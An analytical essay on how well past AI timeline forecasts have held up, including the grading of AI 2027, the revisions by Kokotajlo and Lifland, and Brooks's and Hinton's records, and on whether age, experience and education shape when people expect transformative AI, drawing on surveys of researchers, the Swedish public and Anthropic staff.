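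jessicata finds that people overestimated AI and Todd finds that they underestimated it, because the two sampled different people. Todd used panels, which collect an answer from every member, including those who expect nothing remarkable. jessicata used predictions that people volunteered about the next year, and acknowledges that people mostly volunteer these because they expect something dramatic. The panels are therefore better evidence of what informed people believed.

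Forecasts that are too early and forecasts that are too late can also miss by very different amounts. One prediction in jessicata's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but AI solved one of the problems less than nine months after the deadline. The ESPAI respondents' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Grading predictions only as true or false would penalize the one in jessicata's list, even though it was much closer.

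Todd suggests a rule that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits, since AI now writes essentially all the code at many companies. Amodei also said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. At the slow end of Todd's rule, the roughly three years to the end of 2027 would become nine, and such AI would arrive around the start of 2034. But the rule is based on short-range predictions, many of them about things a test can measure, so it is weak evidence about when AI will surpass almost all humans at almost everything.

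Some bolder claims will prove false when 2026 ends. Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, said in 2025 that within a year AI would probably do any screen-based job better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Epoch AI's trial of AI on its own staff's work shows this has not happened. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research expected that prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. In the same analysis, Redwood expected that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at tasks that take a research engineer a full working day. METR's measurements suggest it already does, at least for tasks with clear instructions.

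### How AI 2027 scored

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month, with numbers. In February 2026, two members of its team, Lifland and Kokotajlo, reviewed everything it had predicted for 2025 and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI's score on the bug-fixing test was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions came true on schedule, including the prediction that agents would sound impressive in demonstrations but struggle to find regular users.

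The grade depended partly on which curve the graders used and how they averaged the results. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model but only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published curve, since that is what readers saw. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the category averages more informative.

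By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. AI progress had sped up, and revenue in particular had overtaken the scenario. Todd points out that in the scenario the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the team had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those about tests in mid-2025. AI had fallen well short of the prediction for the bug-fixing test, so removing it may explain some of the rise.

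The scenario's account of mid-2026 was its weakest part so far. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. Lifland and colleagues thought they would have heard if anything like that had happened. The leading American company in the scenario has also made itself secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, which they don't believe any real company has done. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting how much the public would worry about AI, the same thing that Epoch's forecasters overestimated.

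The scenario runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the end to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Even at 30% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive by mid-2034.

The calculation should therefore not reassure anyone much about dates before 2035. It assumes that the rest of the scenario continues the same kind of progress as the part already graded. The graded predictions are mostly about test scores, revenue and computing power. In the rest of the scenario, AI takes over research and then surpasses people at everything. A forecaster could be right about every test score in 2025 and still be entirely wrong about those later steps.

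### How its authors changed their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their past forecasts in unusual detail. The table gives the years by which each saw a 50% chance of reaching a milestone. It draws on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the group's 2026 updates. AGI here means a system that matches the top human experts, which the group now calls TED-AI, while an Automated Coder only has to replace a company's programmers.

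| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
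| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance by 2040 he had given on a forecasting site. In April 2026 both men moved their AGI medians earlier by about a year and a half. In November both expected fully automated AI research, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027.

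After the group published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his AGI forecast from 2027. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. AI Futures Project explains that the newspapers compared an old modal year with a new median, and that some mistook results based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view.

Specific events caused many of the changes in forecasts. AI Futures Project says that in April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. In 2021 Lifland had given little weight to people who expected AI soon because he thought the subject attracted believers in short timelines. A year later he admitted he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

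Changing a forecast is not in itself a fault, even when the revisions look as erratic as these. Lifland's chance of AGI by 2036 was a little over 10% in 2021, about 20% in 2022 and more than 50% in January 2026. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they put at 50% happen half the time, and let *q* be the probability that their estimate for an event climbs from 10% to 50% or more. The event must happen in at least half of those cases, so its overall chance is at least *q*/2. That chance is 10%, so *q* can't be more than 20%. A good forecaster who started at 10% would make a climb like Lifland's at most one time in five, so the climb is unusual but not enough to show that he forecasts badly.

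The revisions show how quickly a verdict on a forecast can go out of date. In April 2025, one version of the team's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he suspected mistakes in the model. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to right. Three months later, he expected AI to automate all AI research in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

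Lifland's August forecast was also much less definite than its median suggests. Lifland and colleagues put his 10% date for an Automated Coder at June 2027 and his 90% date at October 2070. Hardly any outcome could refute a range that wide. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, so within four years his forecast will either have come true or look badly overconfident.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on the success of "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI's near future that he wrote in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who missed the publication date could take the story for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander is not an independent judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*, but OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the story appeared. The story forecasts how chatbots would develop and spread, and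 it stops before anything transformative happens.

### What a good score says about 2035

Epoch's survey compared the short-range forecasts of people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 with those of people who expected this later. The first group predicted faster progress on the tests. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

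One reason is that people can agree about how AI will score on tests but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for the automation of all remote work is 2045. Erdil's forecast is compatible with fast-rising test scores, because he thinks they are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job. If he and Lifland both expect AI to score 90% on a test and it does, the result gives no reason to favour one forecast over the other.

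The results count against anyone who chose a late date because they expected AI's abilities to improve slowly. A researcher who expected AGI around 2050 because they thought AI could not solve a major mathematical problem before then should now expect AGI sooner. It isn't clear how many researchers had reasoned this carefully. The 2023 ESPAI put machines that beat people at every task in 2047, while the 2024 survey put a single mathematical achievement seven years later, even though such machines should already be capable of it.

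Forecasters who expect little economic change by 2035 have not been proved wrong in a comparable way, since the economy has carried on much as most forecasters expected. Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI becomes more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Revenue is an exception. It has exceeded even bullish forecasts, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. But $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output.

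Nearly all the forecasts that AI has recently beaten covered only one to three years, and 2035 is nine years away. The early forecasts covered longer periods, and the events took at least 1.5 times as long as predicted, and in one case about four times as long. Suppose someone now expects transformative AI at the end of 2030, four years from now. If it takes 1.5 times as long, it arrives at the end of 2032, and if it takes four times as long, it arrives at the end of 2042. To arrive by the end of 2035, it can take at most about 2.25 times as long as expected. Neither four famous predictions nor the recent record can establish how large such errors usually are, because four is a small number and nobody has yet had time to score a nine-year forecast about modern AI.

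The outcomes of several predictions due in the next few years would be better evidence than more test scores. In jessicata's collection, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but doesn't expect American output to grow by more than 15% in any year up to then. If Barnett is right, the argument about transformation would remain open even if nearly all of the scenario's predictions came true. Patel gave 2028 as the median date for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding missing receipts and emailing people for their invoices. This is ordinary, messy work with no single correct answer. If AI still can't do it in 2030, then even if it has proved many theorems, transformative AI by 2035 will look much less likely.

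## Ask how age and experience change how near 2035 seems

A reader of jessicata's collection of predictions wondered whether age explained some of the disagreement, because the older people on the list, usually researchers, seemed to expect AI to improve later. Two people can read the same evidence and still differ about how near 2035 seems if one is 70 and remembers two earlier AI booms that came to little, and the other is 25 and has never worked in a world without deep learning.

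Age could influence a forecast in several ways, which don't all push in the same direction.

| How age might matter | What it predicts for an older forecaster | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The coming years feel shorter | Less change by 2035 | Surveys about how fast past years went by |
| Years one has lived through count for more than other history | A slower expected pace, and smaller revisions after a surprise | Surveys of expected inflation |
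| One remembers promises that failed | Later dates | The careers of individual AI researchers |
| People project exponential growth too low | Later dates, but at any age | Experiments on other kinds of growth |
| One hopes to live to see it | A date near the end of one's own life, so an earlier one than a young person's | A test on 55 AI predictions |

Only one piece of this evidence, the test of whether people hope to live to see AI, used a sample of AI forecasts. The research on how fast time seems to pass, lifetime experience and exponential growth is about other subjects, so applying it to AI is an assumption. The careers can suggest an explanation, but there are too few of them to test it.

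### The felt length of nine years

In 1877 the French philosopher Paul Janet proposed that how long a year feels depends on what fraction of one's life it makes up. The nine years from 2027 through 2035 equal 36% of the life a 25-year-old has lived so far and 13% of a 70-year-old's, so by Janet's rule they would feel 2.8 times as long to the younger person.

Lemlich (1975), in *Subjective Acceleration of Time with Aging*, changed one assumption. He proposed that people compare a new year with how long their life has felt, and not with its length on the calendar. If *S* is the felt length of a life and *R* its real length, then

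d*S*/d*R* = *k*/*S*, which gives *S*² = 2*kR*

The felt length of a life therefore grows with the square root of age, and the felt length of a year is proportional to 1/√*R*. A year at 70 feels about 60% as long as a year at 25, compared with 36% under Janet's rule. Lemlich asked students and older adults how fast time had seemed to pass at different ages, and their answers generally agreed with the formula.

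Memories are weak evidence, though. In *Why does life appear to speed up as people get older?*, Janssen, Naka and Friedman asked 868 Japanese volunteers how rushed they felt now and how rushed they had felt ten years earlier. On a scale from −3 to 3, people aged 16 to 20 rated their present lives 1.23 on average, while people aged 26 to 30 rated their lives ten years earlier −0.33. Unless teenagers' lives became far more hectic within a decade, people forget how busy they used to be, so the past seems slower than it was.

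A better method is to ask people of different ages the same question at the same time. In a 2005 study by Wittmann and Lehnhoff, 499 people in Germany and Austria rated how fast the last ten years had passed, from −2 (very slowly) to 2 (very fast). *Having Children Speeds up the Subjective Passage of Lifetime in Parents* (Wittmann and Mella, 2021) reports that these ratings rose steadily from age 14 to 59 and then levelled off. The 2005 study found no such pattern for the last week, month or year.

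Friedman and Janssen (2010), in *Aging And The Speed Of Time*, surveyed 1,865 adults aged 16 to 80 in two countries. People of all ages thought time passed quickly, and age made very little difference except when they judged the last ten years. In the larger of the two experiments (1,766 people), age explained 4.5% of the variation in answers about the last ten years and 1.4% of the variation in people's average answers over six spans of time. Feeling short of time explained 10%. In the Japanese survey, age explained 3.2% for the last ten years.

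This effect is small. The Japanese figures imply that a 70-year-old would, on average, rate the last decade less than half a point higher than a 25-year-old would. Wittmann and Mella found about the same gap between parents (1.22) and people without children (0.76). Having children may therefore affect how long a decade feels to a forecaster about as much as being 45 years older does.

Janet's rule also predicts that the last year should feel faster to older people, but the surveys contradict it. Older people may judge a year's speed by what is normal for their age, which would hide a real difference, but the same habit should then hide the difference for the decade too. The Psychologist reports a simpler suggestion from Friedman and Janssen, that people may say the decade flew by because they have always heard that time speeds up with age.

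These findings concern the past. The only future period in the Japanese survey was the next hour, and age made no difference to how fast people expected it to pass. It also isn't clear whether feeling that a decade is short would make someone's forecast earlier or later. A 70-year-old who feels this way may think that very little can happen by 2035, or may feel that even 2045 is close. The felt length of time therefore deserves almost no weight as an explanation of why forecasters disagree.

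Recalling past events is a more useful check. Wittmann and Mella cite an experiment in which people listed events from the last five years before judging how fast those years had gone. Those who recalled more than four events said the time had passed more slowly. The year 2035 is nine years away, and nine years ago, in 2017, researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Listing what has happened in AI since then is a better guide to how much could happen by 2035 than any feeling about how long nine years is.

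### What a forecaster has lived through

Economists have better evidence that people learn from their own lifetimes. In *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, Malmendier and Nagel (2016) analysed 57 years of answers to an American survey that asks households how much they expect prices to rise. They found an "experience effect", in which people give too much weight to the inflation of their own lifetimes, although anyone can look up what happened earlier.

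In its simplest form, their rule describes a person with *n* years of experience who expects inflation of *m* and then lives through a year in which it is *x*. The new expectation is

*m* + (*θ*/*n*) × (*x* − *m*)

If *θ* is 1, the person weights every year so far equally. A larger *θ* gives recent years more weight. Malmendier and Nagel estimated it at about 3, so the latest year counts for 12% (3/25) for someone with 25 years of experience and about 4% (3/70) for someone with 70. The same surprise therefore moves the younger person's expectation almost three times as far.

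Older people might differ from younger ones for reasons other than experience, such as what they buy. To check this, Malmendier and Nagel looked at how the gap between the generations changed over the decades. A fixed effect of age would have kept the gap constant, but it changed along with the differences in what each generation had lived through. Testing the idea on AI would take repeated surveys of people of known ages, through years of slow AI progress as well as fast.

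A made-up example shows how much the effect could matter. Suppose AI advanced by 1 unit a year until 2019 and by 3 units a year from 2020 to 2026. A forecaster who remembers the last ten years remembers three slow years and seven fast ones, averaging 2.4 units a year. One who remembers the last fifty remembers 43 slow years and the same seven fast ones, averaging 1.28. Suppose also that transformative AI is 18 units away and each forecaster expects progress to continue at the average pace they remember.

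| Years remembered | Expected pace, all years equal | Date | Expected pace, with *θ* = 3 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | mid-2034 | 2.98 | early 2033 |
| 50 | 1.28 | early 2041 | 1.74 | spring 2037 |

These two forecasters agree on what happened, how far there is to go and how to calculate the date, yet one's date is before 2035 and the other's is after it. Giving recent years more weight makes the older forecaster's date almost four years earlier but doesn't close the gap.

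Neither is necessarily the biased one. If the pace stays at 3, transformative AI arrives at the end of 2032, and the person with the long memory has the larger error. If the last seven years were a burst and the pace drops back to 1, it arrives at the end of 2044, and the person with the short memory has the larger error. A forecaster can do the same calculation with the last ten years and again with the last fifty. If the answers fall on either side of 2035, the forecast depends on how far back the forecaster looks, and the question to investigate is whether the fast pace will last.

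The comparison with inflation is imperfect because everyone who buys food has experienced inflation, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed AI's progress before late 2022. A 70-year-old lawyer who first used ChatGPT at 66 has four years' experience of it, the same as a 25-year-old colleague. If people learn about AI only from their own contact with it, years spent working in AI should matter more than age. But if they judge it by technology in general, age matters, because older people have watched computers, the internet and mobile phones arrive while the world economy kept growing by a few percent a year.

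In a later overview, Malmendier finds experience effects beyond inflation, in home buying, mortgage choices and household spending, and argues that they apply to economic decisions generally. That makes an effect on technology forecasts plausible, but most people lose nothing if their AI forecast is wrong, so they may form it quite differently from how they make economic decisions.

People can also acquire experience second-hand. In *Lifetime Memories of Inflation*, Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion showed people earlier episodes in which inflation had come down. Participants' expectations of inflation fell strongly on average, and months later many of them recalled the episodes as memories of inflation. A 25-year-old who reads about the AI failures of the 1980s may similarly acquire some of the caution of someone who lived through them.

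### Two failed booms

Governments cut funding for AI in the mid-1970s, after a decade of promises like Herbert Simon's. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but dried up again around the end of the decade when the programs disappointed their buyers. Anyone who began a career in AI by 1988 is now about 60 or older.

Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how such a memory might affect a forecast. Someone who counts two failed booms would put the chance that the current one succeeds at 1/(2 + 2), or 25%, while someone who counts no failures would say 50%. But the number of failed booms is the same whatever the forecaster's age. A young forecaster who leaves them out is making a mistake, and so is an older one who counts them and then lowers the forecast again for having been disappointed twice, because that counts them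 double.

Rodney Brooks is the best-documented case of a veteran who expects slow progress. He is a roboticist who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He started graduate work in AI in January 1976 and turns 72 this month. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In many of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

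In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judges that his predictions have held up "pretty well" and that he was overall "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He had expected AI's next big thing to appear between 2023 and 2027 and to come from research that was already published. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He was too optimistic about a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, which he had expected people to be using by 2025.

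In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published this summer, Brooks graded seven more predictions before their dates arrived. Six gave 2027 or 2028 as the earliest possible year, including one for a robot that can carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door. He counts these as safe because nothing close to what they describe exists. In the seventh, he predicted frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, which was too optimistic. Nineteen predictions remain open, including five for things he doesn't expect in his lifetime.

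This is a good record, but a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2028 or 2128. Brooks wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, but nobody could have used his prediction to estimate how many would sell. He also grades himself, and has a category for things that seem to have arrived but fall short of what companies promised, such as driverless taxis that still need human help.

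The list is mostly about machines that move, and it barely covers mathematics and programming, where AI's largest surprises have come. Brooks's scorecard therefore supports late dates for physical work but offers little evidence about office work or research. In one of his newer predictions, he expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, any AI transformation of the economy by 2035 will have to happen largely without robots that can match human dexterity.

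In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that technologies generally develop and spread slowly. He says a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, and even software typically takes twenty or more to spread. He writes that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy each took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI would reach that point in 2072 at the earliest. He thinks people mistake the speed of one stage, usually the hype, for the speed of another.

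A reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, perhaps down to ten years. An unsigned reply, apparently from Brooks, called this the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about all his other examples. It is fair to put the burden of proof on those who think AI is different. But the reply doesn't address a particular reason AI might be, which is that people had to do all the work of improving and installing those earlier technologies, whereas AI may do some of it itself.

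### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton is seven years older than Brooks and worked through the same slumps, spending much of that time on neural networks, which most of the field had dismissed. He used to think AI would take 30 to 50 years to become more intelligent than people. In early 2023, at 75, he changed this to 5 to 20 years, according to Analytics India Magazine. Counted from 2023, his range moved from roughly 2053 to 2073 to roughly 2028 to 2043.

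A lifetime average can't move as fast as Hinton's views did. Under Malmendier and Nagel's rule, a person with fifty years of experience closes only 6% of the gap between expectation and reality in a year. Hinton must have changed his mind about how AI works, rather than just averaging in another year of good progress.

His later revisions are smaller than they sound. In April 2025 he gave a range of 4 to 19 years, which PPC Land describes as a significant acceleration. But he had given the earlier range two years before, so both ends were now a year later, at 2029 and 2044. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. That already looks cautious, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem three months later.

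Recent headlines are harder to use. In November, a Danish newspaper ran Sanganee (2026), *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, under a headline in which Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years. That week, Field (2026) also wrote of a "three-year alarm bell" in *'Sock puppets'*, but that article covered speeches by both Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A headline gives neither a probability nor a definition, so it would be rash to treat 2029 as Hinton's new date.

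Hinton has also made predictions that failed, including one about radiologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's past predictions this autumn. Hinton answered him, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Brooks and Hinton are both in their seventies, and each has spent about fifty years in the field and lived through the same slumps, yet their expectations are very different. Age can't explain this difference, which might instead come from what they worked on. Brooks has spent his career turning robots that worked in the laboratory into products, which takes years of unglamorous effort. Hinton spent his on an idea that seemed hopeless for decades and then, in 2012, overtook its rivals at recognising images almost at once. Each may expect the rest of AI to develop as his own part of it did.

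Hinton and Brooks are also answering different questions. Hinton's dates are for AI that is smarter than people, and Brooks's 50 years are for a changed economy. Both could be right, in which case the world in 2035 would have extremely capable AI and a fairly ordinary growth rate.

### Straight lines and doublings

On television in December 2025, Hinton cited the seven-month doubling in task length and concluded that in a few years AI will do software work that takes a person a month (Fortune, 2025). Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to project this kind of constant-percentage growth much too low, because they continue it in something closer to a straight line.

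Over nine years, a forecast based on repeated doubling differs greatly from one based on growth by a fixed amount. In August 2025, GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would get there in early 2029. Someone who saw the horizon grow by about 69 minutes in the previous seven months, and expected it to grow by the same amount every seven months, would put a month-long task 84 years away.

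Few forecasters would extrapolate progress in a perfectly straight line, but even a partial tendency to do so would make 2035 seem too early for almost anything. This bias could have contributed to the AI researchers' guess, in late 2024, that AI would need until about 2054 to solve a great mathematical problem. But they may equally have thought that such problems need a kind of insight that no trend measures, so their mistake is not good evidence of the bias.

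The bias makes the experience effect worse, though nothing about it implies that older people are more prone to it. When growth is speeding up, any average of past years is below the present pace, and a fifty-year average is further below it than a ten-year average.

People who correct for this tendency may overcorrect and extend a doubling long past the point where money, chips or electricity run out. Drawing the trend both as a straight line and as a doubling, as above, at least shows how much the forecast depends on that choice. The forecaster can then look for reasons why growth would slow before 2035, instead of relying on whether the result looks sensible.

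### Hoping to live to see it

The remaining suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 as the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If it holds, a 25-year-old who expects to live to 85 should predict about 2086, and a 70-year-old who expects to reach 86 should predict 2042. Older forecasters would then give earlier dates than young ones, whereas memories of failed promises would lead them to give later dates.

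Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions in their database for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. They subtracted each person's expected year of death from the year that person predicted AI would arrive, so a prediction that fit the law perfectly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, came within five years of zero.

If the dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the predictor's death to 30 years after, chance alone would put about 17% of them, or nine of the 55, in a ten-year window. The actual figure of 22%, or twelve, is slightly higher, but a difference that small could easily be luck. The mistake in their spreadsheet about who counted as an expert would affect this test only if they had used that column to choose the 55.

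The test counts against the strict law but not against a looser version, that people prefer dates they will live to see. The looser version rules out almost no forecasts for a 25-year-old, who can expect to live into the 2080s, but it rules out anything after the early 2040s for a 70-year-old. Testing it would require comparing old and young forecasters with similar knowledge to see whether the older ones avoid dates just after their own likely deaths.

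Not everyone hopes for AI, either. Hinton regards it as a danger, so wishful thinking should have kept his dates late, but he moved them earlier. Brooks has a category for developments he doesn't expect to live to see. If motives affect forecasts, they probably make hopeful people's dates earlier and frightened people's later, whatever their age.

The law predicts that the date a forecaster gives for AI should stay the same as they grow older, because their expected year of death hardly changes. This differs from the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, which would have the date move back by a year every year. Ray Kurzweil, who will be 81 in 2029, has stood by that year as his date for AI passing the Turing test, which fits the law quite well. But he derived the date from trends in computing power, and a forecaster who believed those trends at 30 would have had no reason to change it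 either.

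## Compare the expectations of older, younger, expert and lay observers

Few published surveys record both people's ages and when they expect AI. The two most useful ones, of AI researchers in 2016 and of the Swedish public in 2024, don't support the impression that older people expect AI later, but neither is strong enough to rule it out.

### Seniority among AI researchers

In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered Katja Grace's first survey. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports that neither the number of years since respondents began their doctorates nor their citation counts predicted when they expected HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people).

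The survey rules out a huge effect of seniority, but it could easily have missed a difference of ten years. The best estimate is that a researcher one standard deviation more senior than average expected to wait about 10% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer. Since the group as a whole expected to wait 45 years, the more senior researcher might have expected to wait anywhere from 38 to 64 years.

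Seniority is also a poor substitute for age in this sample, because comparing people who started in 2004 with people who started in 2012 gives little evidence about what a 70-year-old would expect. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so very few can have remembered the failed booms of the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers who did not respond had been in the field longer on average (11.1 years, against 8.6 for those who did). Two-thirds of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. For someone with a six-year career, that half began in 2013, just after deep learning took off.

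The 2023 ESPAI also has a table by seniority, but it covers the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, not when AI will arrive. A researcher who expects AI in 2030 may worry less about catastrophe than one who expects it in 2070.

### Where the researchers had studied

Geography made a much larger difference. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years (2046), while those who had been in North America expected it in 74 years (2090). After allowing for seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question, the North American group expected to wait about 2.9 times as long as the Asian group, and the European group about 1.7 times as long.

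The gap is much less consistent for particular jobs. The table shows how many years from 2016 each group thought it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do the work.

| Work | Studied in Asia | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
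| Every occupation | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Asians and North Americans agreed almost exactly about when machines would replace truck drivers. For AI research, Europeans expected a date 29 years earlier than Asians did, although Asians usually gave the earlier dates. The gap between Asia and North America was 44 years for HLMI but only 15 for AI research, even though a machine that can do every task can also do AI research. The regional difference may therefore depend a good deal on how people understood "every task", and it would be rash to conclude from it that Asians are generally more optimistic about AI.

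Many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working on other continents, so their current surroundings can't fully explain the difference. All the respondents published at the same conferences and could read the same papers. Since their forecasts still depend this much on where they went to university, something other than the evidence about AI is affecting at least one of the groups.

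### Older and younger Swedes

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of the Swedish public conducted between June and October 2024. Of 4,046 randomly sampled adults, 1,026 completed the questionnaire. Respondents said whether AI would bring about each of six developments and, if so, when, choosing from periods that ranged from less than a year to more than 20 years.

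A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link. A negative figure in the last column means that older people expected the event sooner.

| Development | Never | Within ten years, so by 2034 | Correlation between age and expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large rise in unemployment | 59% | 28% | −0.13 |
| AI does every kind of job as well as people | 72% | 13% | −0.12, not significant |
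| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 66% | 10% | −0.19 |

The correlations for the other three developments were also negative, though not statistically significant. These negative correlations are the opposite of the common impression. The effect is small, since even the largest correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation for jobs is almost the same as that for unemployment, and was probably not significant because fewer people expected the event, about 265 compared with 390.

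The main weakness of the result is that the correlations cover only people who thought the event would happen, which leaves out between 59% and 72% of those who answered. A made-up example shows how much that could matter.

| Answer | 100 younger adults | 100 older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 20 | 12 |
| Later | 20 | 8 |
| Never | 60 | 80 |

In the younger group, 20% expect the event within ten years, compared with 12% in the older group. The older group seems to expect it sooner only if we leave out people who don't expect it at all. Among those who do expect it, 60% of the older group and 50% of the younger group put it within ten years.

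Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted Swedish respondents by their pattern of answers into optimists, ambivalents and sceptics. Only 11% of the optimists expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of the ambivalents. The odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent were 1.64 times as high for older respondents as for younger ones. Older Swedes may therefore have been more likely to think that superintelligence would never come, while the minority who did expect it gave earlier dates. However, the overall effect of age on group membership fell just short of statistical significance, so this evidence is only suggestive.

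People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly gave later dates for superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14), and older people rated their knowledge lower (−0.31). Controlling for self-rated knowledge weakens the correlation between age and predicted date from −0.19 to roughly −0.15. Self-rated knowledge therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent effect of age, though it doesn't measure how much people actually know.

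### Worry is a separate question

Other surveys that compare age groups or career stages mostly measure attitudes. Anthropic surveyed users of its Claude models and found that early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to worry about AI displacing them. This doesn't necessarily mean they expect AI to be more capable or to arrive sooner. Employers may already be hiring fewer graduates, and junior employees have more working years left to lose.

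Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, about a "night and day" gap between apprehensive Americans and optimistic AI experts. This gap also doesn't show which group expects powerful AI sooner, since someone can be apprehensive because they think it is close.

Adding a question about dates to a large poll could cheaply settle whether age is related to when people expect transformative AI. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly. A sample of that size would be large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.01. The question should offer "never" as an answer, and the analysis should include the people who choose it.

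### Anthropic's staff and American adults

Expectations differ far more between Anthropic employees and the US public than between age groups in either of the surveys above. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, asking both groups largely the same questions.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
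|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| What share of your own working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average, among those with jobs | 75% on average |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Does a suitable task already take a quarter of the time or less with AI? | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

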